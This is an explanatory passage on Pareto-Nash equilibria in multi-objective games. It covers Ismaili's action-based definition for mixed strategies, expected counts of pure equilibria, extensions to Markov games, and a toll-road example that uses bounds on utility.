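In an ordinary game, every pure equilibrium is still an equilibrium when players may mix. Ismaili noticed that this fails for Pareto-Nash equilibria, as Shapley defined them for mixed strategies. The example uses the vectors (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), which are the three vectors above with 1 added to every entry. Choosing (2, 2) is an equilibrium if the player may only use pure strategies, but not if the player may mix, because some mixtures of the other two vectors dominate it.

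Ismaili regards this as a flaw, since a risk-averse player might well prefer a guaranteed (2, 2) to a gamble between lopsided outcomes, and proposes comparing actions instead of mixtures. A mixed profile is then an equilibrium if, given the others' strategies, no action that a player uses with positive probability is dominated by another single action. Every equilibrium under Shapley's definition still qualifies, so existence carries over. Every pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium also qualifies.

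Ismaili's definition can accept a mixture whose average is worse than another available one. It accepts a coin toss between (2, 2) and (4, 1), which averages (3, 1.5), although choosing (4, 1) with probability 5/6 and (1, 4) with probability 1/6 averages (3.5, 1.5). Shapley's definition therefore suits players who care about their average vector, while Ismaili's suits players who care about each outcome.

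### How many there are

There tend to be many pure Pareto-Nash equilibria. In Ismaili's model, n players have α actions each, and against any choices by the others, each player has exactly β undominated actions, drawn at random. The average number of pure Pareto-Nash equilibria is then βⁿ, by the same count that gave an average of one pure equilibrium for random single-objective games.

The number of equilibria also stays fairly close to its average. With five players and two undominated actions each, the average is 32, and Ismaili shows that the number lies between 16 and 48 with probability at least 7/8. This holds however many actions each player has in total, so the equilibria can still be a tiny share of the profiles. If each player has ten actions, about 32 of the 100,000 profiles are equilibria.

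The fixed β is a simplification, but the average number of pure Pareto-Nash equilibria is easy to calculate without it when there are two objectives and all payoffs are independent random draws. If a player's actions are ranked by the first objective, the j-th best is undominated only if it beats the j − 1 actions above it in the second objective, which has probability 1/j. A player with ten actions therefore has 1 + ½ + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, undominated actions on average. A game with five such players has an average of 2.93⁵, or about 216, pure Pareto-Nash equilibria. Conflict between the objectives raises this number.

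In Ismaili's example, five shops in a seaside town each choose between two activities, such as renting out bikes or buggies. The two objectives are sales revenue and the natural resources that remain, and each shop's payoffs depend on its own choice and its neighbours' choices. With random whole-number payoffs, 13 of the 32 profiles are Pareto-Nash equilibria.

### Games with several stages

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, extended the existence result to Markov games, in which players act over several steps and their actions influence the next state. A policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each step and state. Each player receives a payoff vector at every step and compares policies by their average total payoff vector.

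The proof again works with any strictly positive weights. We can find an equilibrium of the scalarised game by working backwards, as for games played in turns, except that the players in each state choose at the same time and may need mixed strategies. This equilibrium is Pareto-Nash by the same argument as for a single step.

Lin and colleagues also proved the converse, that every Pareto-Nash equilibrium of such a game is an equilibrium for some strictly positive weights. The proof is harder than for a one-step game because a player's total does not depend linearly on their policy. The total does depend linearly on how often each state-action pair occurs, so the totals a player can reach still form a polygon or, in higher dimensions, a polytope.

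The theorem guarantees an equilibrium in randomised policies, but not in pure ones. Matching Pennies is a Markov game with one step and one state, and it has no pure equilibrium. A Markov game can lack a pure equilibrium even if every step has an exact potential. In one such game, two people show their coins at the first step and nobody is paid. At the second step nobody has a choice, and person 2 pays person 1 a dollar if the coins matched, while person 1 pays person 2 a dollar if they differed. No one's action affects the payments in the step where it is taken, so a constant is an exact potential for each step. But the whole game is still Matching Pennies, so it has no pure equilibrium.

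### Which switches it rules out

A Pareto-Nash equilibrium rules out exactly the switches that every strictly increasing utility function would favour. Every such function favours a switch if the new payoff vector dominates the old one. If the new vector differs from the old one but does not dominate it, it is lower in some objective, and a player who puts enough weight on that objective will not switch.

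But a real player has a particular utility function, and may want to make a switch that a player with a different one would refuse. In the four-resource game, every switch trades a minute for a euro or the reverse, so all four profiles are Pareto-Nash equilibria. Yet with weights (1, 2) and (2, 1), as we saw, none is a pure equilibrium.

We can still list the Pareto-Nash equilibria from the payoff vectors alone. As long as the utility functions are strictly increasing, every pure equilibrium is on this list. Rigby thought such a list would probably have let the combat analysts discard many pairs of strategies.

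Partial knowledge of the utility functions can shorten the list. Ismaili suggests placing linear limits on them and treating each extreme case as a new objective. The three drivers choose between the short road, with its shared €12 toll, and the ring road, which costs €2 in fuel. The short road is always faster and the ring road always cheaper, so without further information every allocation is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. If we know that each driver values a euro at between 1.5 and 4 minutes, the two new objectives are each driver's total cost in minutes at 1.5 minutes per euro and at 4 minutes per euro.

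| What we know about the value of a euro | Possible numbers of cars on the short road |
|---|---|
| Only that it is positive | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Between 1.5 and 4 minutes | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Between 1.5 and 2 minutes | 2 |

In the last row, having two cars on the short road is an equilibrium for any rates within the range, even if the three drivers' rates differ.
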